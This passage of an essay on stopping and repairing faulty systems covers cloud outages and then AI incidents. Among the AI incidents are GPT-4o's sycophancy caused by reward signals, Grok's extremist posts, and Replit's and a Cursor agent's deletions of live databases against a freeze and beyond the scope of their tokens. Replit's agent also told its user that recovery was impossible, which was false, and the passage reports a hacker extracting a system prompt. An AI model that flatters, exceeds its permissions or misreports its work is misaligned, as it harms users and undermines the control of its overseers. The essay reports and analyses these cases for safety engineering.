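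Microsoft recommends keeping only a minimal part of a security product in the kernel and reading rule files in an ordinary program, where a crash is recoverable. Microsoft had already moved some of its own code out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but that Windows still needs significant work before a robust security product can work without a kernel component.

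### A fix that could not reach the failed machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected machines that had been off or disconnected in between, but did little for those that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

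CrowdStrike delivered its updates over the internet, and a machine that crashed at startup might not stay online long enough to receive one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart each machine in case it could download the good file before crashing again. It recommended a network cable because a wired machine gets online considerably faster than one on Wi-Fi.

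If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, which might require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. For cloud servers, administrators could detach the disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the bad file and move the disk back. Each repair was simple, but at 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take about two million hours. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that companies spent millions of hours on manual work.

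Meyers told the House hearing that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer. He said that automated repair methods followed "within the next day or so" and accounted for most of the recovery, although he dated them in his written statement to 22 July, three days after the crash. CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by the evening of 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so more than 3% of the crashed machines were still out of action on 24 July.

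The outage led airlines to cancel about 3,000 flights and delay 11,800 more, according to PYMNTS. Hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble taking calls. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found downtime at 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. The study measured those services over the internet, and 58.5% of them either could not be classified or showed no direct link to clinical care, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed.

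### Google's red button

Google Cloud rents out computing power and storage. When a customer's program asks one of these services to do something, a system called Service Control checks that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. In its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints, Google traces the outage of 12 June 2025 to code it had added to this system two weeks earlier.

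Google had released the code one region at a time to catch faults before they reached everyone. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

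Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Google had released the code with a kill switch, a "red-button" for turning off that part of the policy checks. The button was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete after 40. Smaller regions began to recover first.

Google met every condition of the argument from ownership. Its engineers could read the code, understood the fault almost at once, and had a switch for the specific software that was failing. Even instant diagnosis would have saved at most ten minutes. The engineers spent the other half-hour preparing the switch and rolling it out to every region.

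The bad policy had spread in seconds, but the button took 15 minutes to roll out once it was ready. Some of this delay may have been sensible caution, because an instant worldwide change had just caused the outage.

The red button can also be counted as a success. Without it, engineers would have had to write, test and release a fix while Service Control was down, which would probably have taken much longer than 40 minutes. But the outage was long by Google's own standards. *The Calculus of Service Availability* allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Forty minutes is three-quarters of that, and the 2 hours 40 minutes in the worst-hit region is about three years' allowance.

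ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the company's own internet monitoring, broadly supports Google's timeline. ThousandEyes detected problems at Spotify, Fitbit and other services from about 11:00 a.m. Pacific time and found the outage mostly over by 1:40 p.m. Google acknowledged that backlogs affected several products for up to another hour.

### The restart surge

The us-central1 region, in Iowa, was the slowest to recover. Once the button had disabled the faulty code, Service Control's servers there could restart properly, but they all requested information from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google calls this a "herd effect".

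Such a surge may not clear by itself. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive. Ten thousand servers restart together, and each sends a request. Any server that gets no answer within two seconds gives up and sends another.

After two seconds the database has answered 2,000 servers. The other 8,000 time out and resend their requests, but their old requests are still in the queue. The database spends the next eight seconds answering those expired requests, and by then the second round has expired too. Every two seconds the queue gains 8,000 requests and loses 2,000. Although the database is working at full speed, no server after the first 2,000 gets an answer in time.

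The standard remedy is randomised exponential backoff. After each failure, a server increases its maximum wait, typically by doubling it, and retries at a random moment within that period. If the 8,000 remaining servers spread their next attempts over 32 seconds, the database receives an average of 250 requests a second, a quarter of what it can handle, and has time to clear the old queue. Repeated doubling eventually makes the period long enough, even if nobody knows the database's capacity. The retry times must also be random, because servers that all waited exactly 32 seconds would return together and cause another surge.

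Service Control lacked this protection, so Google's engineers had to limit how quickly new copies of the program could start. They also sent some of the traffic to other databases. If Google measured the 2 hours 40 minutes from the first crashes, us-central1 took about two hours to recover after the button had reached every region.

### How Amazon deleted its own addresses

Amazon's outage began with a race condition. The company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a database service called DynamoDB that many of its other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

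AWS changes those addresses constantly as it adds machines or as machines fail. One program, the Planner, draws up new lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of the copies collided in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025:

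1. One Enactor picks up a plan, checks that it is newer than the plan already in use, and starts applying it. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans.
3. Another Enactor takes one of the newer plans, applies it quickly everywhere, and starts deleting plans that are now far out of date.
4. The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces the new plan with its old one. It does not repeat its earlier check, which is no longer valid.
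5. The other Enactor's clean-up finds the old plan and deletes it, although it is now in use. DynamoDB's main name no longer leads to any address.

Deleting the active plan also prevented any Enactor from applying another, so the automation could not repair the error. Having several Enactors protected AWS against the failure of any one, but it also made this collision possible.

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage. They could see that the addresses were missing and put them back without understanding the race condition, which made the outage easier to deal with than the Therac-25's editing fault. They had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the old, empty records.

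### Another twelve hours

The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours after AWS repaired the original fault. Most of the trouble in those hours involved EC2, the AWS service for renting virtual servers.

EC2's management system keeps a "lease" on each physical machine it uses, and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, but EC2 could not start a new one on a machine without a lease.

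When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. As in the example of the overloaded database, the system kept working without making progress, which AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so engineers tried several remedies carefully to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the management system, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

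The next bottleneck was the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. It had a large backlog, so customers could start servers, but those servers had no working connection. The delay also disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many servers. An automatic health check tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and removed them, then put them back when a later check succeeded.

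The constant changes overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service, including working equipment. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36, and the extra connection errors stopped. Network settings were reaching new servers at normal speed by 10:36, and AWS then gradually lifted its limits on customers' requests.

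AWS did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 a.m. the next day, after the official end of the outage. Businesses that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect also had trouble for much of the outage, with callers hearing busy tones or silence.

Faster diagnosis would have helped AWS more than Google. The leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours, so an earlier repair would have left fewer to renew and might have prevented the collapse. Once the collapse had begun, though, knowing why the addresses had vanished did not help clear the queues.

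After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while engineers fixed the race condition. This was a sensible use of a kill switch because it removed the chance of a repeat. But it also took away the automation that AWS relied on to keep hundreds of thousands of DynamoDB address records up to date. The switch would have done little good during the outage itself, because stopping the Enactors would not have restored the addresses, and by then the Enactors could no longer apply any plans.

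### When the repair tools fail too

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how a failure can cut engineers off from the tools they need to fix it. Facebook (2021) explains that a command meant to measure spare capacity during routine maintenance disconnected all its data centres from one another. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers could then no longer reach the data centres, which they were designed to treat as a fault in their own connections, so they withdrew from the internet. Engineers could not connect to the data centres, even through the separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools failed because they relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where security measures made it slow to get in and hard to modify the equipment. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds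 that staff could not enter their offices because the security log-in ran on Facebook's own systems, and that the outage lasted seven hours. Engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden return of traffic and electrical load could have caused new failures. They had practised for this in "storm" drills, which simulate the loss of a service or a whole region, but had never simulated the loss of the entire network. Facebook argues that the strict security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, calls the company negligent for letting a single action have such consequences without a further safeguard.

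Google and AWS had milder versions of the same problem. Google's public status page ran on systems that the outage had brought down, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud lost that too, much as FirstEnergy's operators had lost their alarms in 2003. AWS engineers had to repair key internal tools, which took until 1:15 a.m., before they could continue the recovery. AWS customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

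Engineers may also lose access to a kill switch just when they need it if they have to log in through the failing system to reach it. Google has promised to keep its monitoring and communications running when Google Cloud is down. Facebook had a separate emergency network, but it failed along with the main one.

### Staged release, failing open and limits on speed

CrowdStrike and Google both released new code in stages but simultaneously sent all their systems the data that controlled it. CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but the rule files went to every customer in a single session. The bad file was, as CrowdStrike stresses, configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver", but it determined what the code did. Similarly, at Knight Capital, a flag on incoming orders had reactivated code that nobody had used for years.

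CrowdStrike now sends rule files to its own machines first, then to customers who volunteer as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can also delay or refuse the files. If the file of 19 July had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, and the crashes would probably have been obvious within minutes. Google has also promised to spread policy data gradually enough to catch mistakes. But customers who wait for a security update go without its protection in the meantime, as Meyers pointed out at the hearing.

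These ideas predated the CrowdStrike outage. Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had released an update in 2007 that crashed Windows machines in much the same way. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, moving code out of the kernel and letting machines return automatically to a working state. Automatic rollback addresses the main reason CrowdStrike's recovery was slow, because a machine can repair itself without being online.

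Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that if one of its checks breaks, the request still goes through. This makes sense for quotas, where the worst result is that a customer briefly uses too much, but it would be dangerous for permissions, because strangers might read private data. The interlocks missing from the Therac-25 would have needed to do the opposite and block the beam whenever a check failed. Google Cloud reports that in February 2026 a configuration change disrupted a safety filter used by all its Gemini AI models, and many customers' requests failed over almost two hours. For a safety filter, refusing requests may well be better than answering them unchecked.

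Failing open also requires the system to detect that a check has broken. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage the system did respond, but with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. ThousandEyes suspects that something similar happened to Spotify during Google's outage, with some servers treating the blank policy fields as a refusal of permission.

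AWS is adding an automatic speed limit that caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, so that a faulty check cannot take too many working servers out of service. It is also improving the limits on incoming work in the system that sends out network settings, so that the system accepts less as its queue grows. Finally, it is building tests for the recovery of EC2's lease system, because it had no procedure for that recovery in October.

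These limits can make a recovery safer without making it fast. In October 2026 a power failure shut down part of Google's London cloud region. Electricity was back in the data halls after about 80 minutes, but the main disruption lasted 6 hours 8 minutes. Customers' work had shifted automatically to neighbouring data centres and overloaded some of them. At the failed site, engineers delayed restarting services while thousands of storage devices recovered from the power loss, because customers could have lost data if services had restarted too soon.

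## Chatbots and AI agents, 2025–2026: what happened when their owners had to correct them

The faults in the earlier cases lay in rules that programmers had written, though GE needed eight weeks to find one of them. In 2025 and 2026, companies also had to correct models that had learned their behavior from data and were already in public use. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. Elon Musk's company xAI silenced its chatbot Grok after it praised Hitler in public. Two AI agents, which can carry out tasks with other software as well as answer questions, deleted business databases. One was a coding agent from the company Replit, and the other was used by PocketOS, a small software firm.

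| Moment | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, 2025 | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | 24 April | 7 July, about 11 p.m. | By 18 July | 24 April |
| Someone notices | By 27 April | 8 July, morning | 18 July | Within 10 minutes |
| Someone stops it | 27–29 April | 8 July, about 3 p.m. | Too late to stop | Too late to stop |
| Someone understands | Partly, by 2 May | By 11 July | How it reached the data: within days | How it reached the data: within days |
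| The harm ends | 29 April | 8 July, for new posts | 19 July, when a rollback worked | By 27 April, when the host recovered the data |

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

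The April update combined several changes, which OpenAI hoped would make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

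An invented example shows how this could happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 25%, it still wins by 7.25 to 6.75, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Starting from 10%, two changes that each added 15 percentage points to the ratings' share would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would reverse the result.

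The technical term for this fault is sycophancy. According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

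### The tests it passed

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it.

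Some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model before release reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody named sycophancy. OpenAI went with its measurements over these impressions, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a staged release, the precaution CrowdStrike had not taken with its rule files in 2024. Staging a release protects people only if someone can recognise the fault in the first group. Crashes are obvious even in a small group, but a model that flatters 1% of its users may get better ratings from them, and in this case the flattery made the first group happier.

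### Restoring the old version before finding the cause

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched the reaction over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back overnight and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

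About three of those five days passed before OpenAI was sure it had a problem. It then restored the old version without waiting to diagnose the cause, so a faster diagnosis would not have saved time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed better training techniques and system prompts as work still to come. On 2 May, after the old version was back in use, the company gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed, but it could not say which had mattered most. It had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

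Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage post-mortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". An engineer investigating an outage can often point to the line of code that failed, but OpenAI's best explanation was that the trouble came from combining adjustments, many of which it had tested separately beforehand. Three changes can be combined in four ways (three pairs, or all three together), but ten can be combined in 1,013, and each combination is a different model to train and test.

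Rolling back avoided all that work because OpenAI needed only the old weights and some confidence that the old model had been good enough. Knight Capital's rollback in 2012 had spread its fault because incoming orders still carried a flag that the old program misread. The messages people sent to ChatGPT had not changed in any comparable way, so the old model worked as it had a week earlier.

Rolling back the update removed its improvements along with the flattery. It also restored a model whose sycophancy OpenAI's staff had already been discussing. If every earlier version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to repair the trained behaviour itself, which is a separate research problem.

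Some people outside OpenAI looked for the cause in the system prompt. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden prompt and compared it with the one used after the rollback. The hacker picked out changes that could explain the flattery. The prompt's wording may have contributed, but OpenAI attributed the problem to training.

### Grok's sixteen hours

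At least part of the fault in Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X, was in text that anyone at xAI could read. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok and accidentally restored a set of retired instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which quotes xAI's explanation, describes antisemitic replies, praise for Hitler and a post in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Some of this behavior was unprovoked.

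xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and says it began investigating immediately. The change had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. If staff noticed before noon, Grok kept posting for at least three hours afterwards. They needed no diagnosis to silence it. The shutdown was also partial: Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately.

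To find the cause, xAI's staff ran "ablations", which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. They traced the behaviour to three passages:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these passages led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

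Someone reading the instructions probably could not have predicted this. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and matching the tone of a post is harmless when the post is a joke about the weather. The effect of a sentence depends on the weights that process it, so xAI had to experiment to find the fault, even though the instructions were in plain English. But the experiments were quick, because deleting a sentence takes seconds and requires no retraining. xAI could publish the exact wording it blamed within four days of the change, while OpenAI had a list of suspected causes a week after finishing its own release.

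xAI removed the retired code, reorganised the system around it and published Grok's new system prompt. Like Knight, it could have deleted its retired code long before.

### Was the model itself sound?

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. xAI's experiments suggest that Grok would not have posted this material without the three passages, but they do not show that a differently trained model would have posted it with them, so they do not rule out the model as a contributing cause.

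Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. She also points to another instruction, added by xAI over the previous holiday weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. CBS News cites an investigation which found that xAI had told the people helping to train Grok to look out for "woke ideology" in its answers. PC Gamer quotes Musk describing the fault as Grok being "too eager to please", which sounds more like a habit learned in training than the effect of a stray line of text.

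Training alone would not explain why Grok changed so much overnight, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out. The article also quotes an outside expert who said it was hard to be sure without knowing what was in the training data. The most likely explanation is that the instructions xAI later removed triggered tendencies already in the model's weights. If so, removing the instructions left those tendencies in place, and another badly worded instruction might trigger them again.

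This was xAI's second such incident in two months. In May it had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for a brief period in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The July posts caused trouble even after xAI switched off Grok's public replies that month, because copies were already online. xAI found that when users asked a newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web and came across a viral joke about "MechaHitler". Willison records that xAI responded by editing the instructions again.

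### Replit's code freeze

Grok followed written instructions too closely. Replit's agent had the opposite fault.

Replit lets people create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app this way. He declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

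How long the deletion took is uncertain. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as saying it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been working on the app for only nine days, so the agent may have been wrong about the seconds too. A stop button would have been little use to him, because he ordered the freeze and came back to find the records gone, according to *Fast Company*, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

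The freeze was only a written instruction, so the agent could still delete data. An interlock would have rejected the command however the agent interpreted Lemkin's warnings, but Replit had none. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* explains that previews, tests and the live app all shared one database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that on 20 July, the agent violated another freeze seconds after Lemkin complained that nobody could enforce one on Replit.

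Lemkin lost more time because he relied on the agent for advice about recovery. It told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and by 19 July he had his data back. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack (2025), already stated that a rollback covered database changes, but the agent did not have access to that documentation. heise online puts his loss at around 100 working hours. SaaStr gives about the same figure for all the time he had spent on the app before the deletion, so his permanent loss was probably much smaller.

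Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and began separating test databases from live ones, restricting the agent to the test databases by default. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode in which it could discuss plans without changing anything. Replit could do all of this without finding out why the model had deleted the data. Separating the databases was the most valuable change because it works even when the agent ignores instructions.

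### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates its accident to 24 April 2026, nine months after Lemkin's. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account, which runs as follows:

1. A coding agent made by Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, is doing a routine job in a test copy of the system. Its login details do not match.
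2. The agent sets out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the equivalent of a disk.
3. It searches for a token, a kind of password for programs, and finds one in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gives access to the whole account.
4. The agent sends one command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Railway's system deletes the live database, and the backups attached to it disappear too.

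The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick compared with most of the earlier incidents, but by then a kill switch on the agent could not have prevented the deletion.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. It had done so by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups"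 at another site. The agent's command had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted data at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that this accident prompted the change. With the delay, Crane would still have had 47 hours and 50 minutes to cancel the deletion when he raised the alarm. The delay does not rely on the agent's judgement or on anyone watching at the time.

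Four companies each controlled part of this system. Anthropic held the model's weights, Cursor had built the agent around the model, PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it, and Railway carried out the deletion. Railway made the most useful repair, although it could neither read nor change the model.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, puts more of the blame on PocketOS, which it fairly criticises for leaving a powerful token in its code and letting its independent backups lapse. The article also weakens part of Railway's defence, Abdelwahab's claim that a token with the right, narrower access was available. When The Daily WTF's writer tried the service, even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing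 the live web addresses could also have deleted the live database.

### Apologies and typed orders to stop

Both agents produced dramatic apologies. Replit's wrote that it had panicked, and the one at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presented that list as the agent "on the record, in writing", a description The Daily WTF rightly disputes. A language model asked to explain itself can use its rules and the question to write a plausible reply, whether or not that reply describes what caused the action. Replit's agent was just as fluent when it wrongly told Lemkin that his data was beyond recovery. A record of commands can show what an agent did, but finding out why its weights led to those commands requires other methods.

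A typed order to stop is no more dependable. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and Cursor's agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent. Such an order works as a kill switch only if something outside the model enforces it.

### Why the damage stayed small

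Nobody is known to have died in any of these four incidents, and the remedies worked. OpenAI and xAI could change what every user received because they ran their services centrally. OpenAI had kept the earlier weights, and copies of both databases had survived. There is no sign that any of the models acted to prevent its own correction. The four cases are therefore poor evidence that companies cannot withdraw a faulty model, or that they could withdraw one that resisted correction or had spread beyond their servers.

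The harm from the GPT-4o update is the hardest to measure. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the flattery pushed one in 100,000 of them into a seriously bad decision, that would be 5,000 people, and OpenAI would have had no obvious way to find them. Nobody knows the true rate, and many of the 500 million may not have used the faulty version in the few days it was live.

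Later reports about agents are less reassuring and less certain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who said in September 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent had erased 48,218 files. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered an agent with access to a Swedish television production's server. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work and says the broadcast has been postponed. The producers cannot restore the work if they kept no other copy.

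## What the cases share and where they differ

Times in this table run from when the fault took effect or, for the Therac-25, from the first overdose. "Understood" means someone could name the cause.

| Case | Who could change the code | Stop, and whether anyone used it | Noticed | Understood | Stopped | Recovered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | AECL | Withdrawing the machines; yes, late | Weeks | 10 months for one fault, 20 for another | 20 months | 26 months, for the machines | Interlocks outside the software |
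| 2003 blackout | GE | Cutting off some customers; no | 88 minutes | About 8 weeks | Never | Up to 4 days | A check on the alarms |
| Knight Capital | Knight | Disconnecting the router; yes, late | Minutes | Wrongly at first | 45 minutes | Days, at a loss | An enforced trading limit |
| Lion Air 610 | Boeing | Cut-out switches; no | Seconds | 9 days | Never | Never | Any mention of MCAS in the manuals |
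| Ethiopian 302 | Boeing | Cut-out switches; yes | Seconds | 4 months earlier | 38 seconds | Never | A workable way to restore the trim |
| CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | Withdrawing the file; yes | Within 78 minutes | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Almost 6 days | A trial on a few machines |
| Google Cloud | Google | Red button; yes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to 2 h 40 min | Protection against a restart surge |
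| Amazon | AWS | Disabling the automation; only afterwards | Within 50 minutes | 50 minutes, for the source | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min | A tested recovery procedure |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Restoring the old model; yes | Up to 3 days | Partly, in 8 days | 3–5 days | 5 days | A required test for flattery |
| Grok | xAI | Disabling public replies; yes | By the next morning | 4 days | 16 hours | 16 hours, for new posts | Deletion of retired instructions |
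| Replit | Replit | A written freeze; the agent ignored it | Same day | Days | Too late | About a day | A separate test database |
| PocketOS | Four companies, each in part | Nothing fast enough | 10 minutes | Days | Too late | 3 days | A delay before deletion |

The last four rows involve learned models, which may need a different kind of repair, so the rest of the comparison covers only the eight cases of written software.

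In those eight cases, understanding the fault sooner did not reliably lead to a better outcome. Boeing and the FAA had understood the MCAS fault for four months when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed. GE took eight weeks to find the bug in its alarm software, but FirstEnergy had its alarms back the morning after they failed because it could restart the system without knowing the cause.

### Six ways to lose control

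Several things have to go right between the start of a fault and the end of its harm. Someone has to learn of the fault in time and be willing to stop the system. The remedy has to suit the fault, stopping has to leave things safe, and any repair has to reach whatever is broken. The cases include failures at every one of these points:

1. **The harm was faster than people.** The Therac-25's beam could pass the prescribed dose in about three thousandths of a second. Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds.
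2. **The monitoring failed.** FirstEnergy's alarms went quiet, and its operators took the silence as good news. The Therac-25's console suggested an underdose when the patient had received an enormous overdose.
3. **People hesitated to stop.** FirstEnergy never cut off any customers, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. Stopping had a definite and immediate cost, while the cost of carrying on was uncertain.
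4. **A repair spread the fault.** Knight's rollback took the defective code from one server to eight.
5. **The stop left a dangerous state.** The Ethiopian crew disconnected MCAS with the stabilizer still badly out of position. Knight stopped trading with billions of dollars in shares it did not want.
6. **The fix could not arrive, or it overloaded the system.** CrowdStrike's corrected file could not reach machines that kept crashing. Google's restarting servers swamped a database, and Amazon's recovering systems collapsed under their own backlog.

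Knight's 45 minutes probably included all but the last item on this list. Better debugging would have helped most with the rollback, because staff who knew which code was faulty would not have removed the good code from seven servers. It can also reduce hesitation, since people stop a system more readily when they are sure it is to blame. But it cannot protect a patient from a beam that injures in milliseconds, or keep a computer online long enough to download a fix.

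### Were these accidents inevitable?

Some systems may be bound to have accidents however well their owners run them. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) recalls reaching this view after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties Perrow blamed. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that people cannot see or immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in surprising ways and their effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening.

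Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. He excludes the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he considers management failures. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

Amazon's outage fits his description well. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system could keep working if one failed, and two of them collided. Perrow had warned that redundancy adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite an example from 1966, when a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. At AWS, the failure also spread from one system to the next, as one would expect in tightly coupled systems. But the original collision was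 hardly inevitable. It would have been much less likely if the slow Enactor had rechecked the age of its plan just before applying it.

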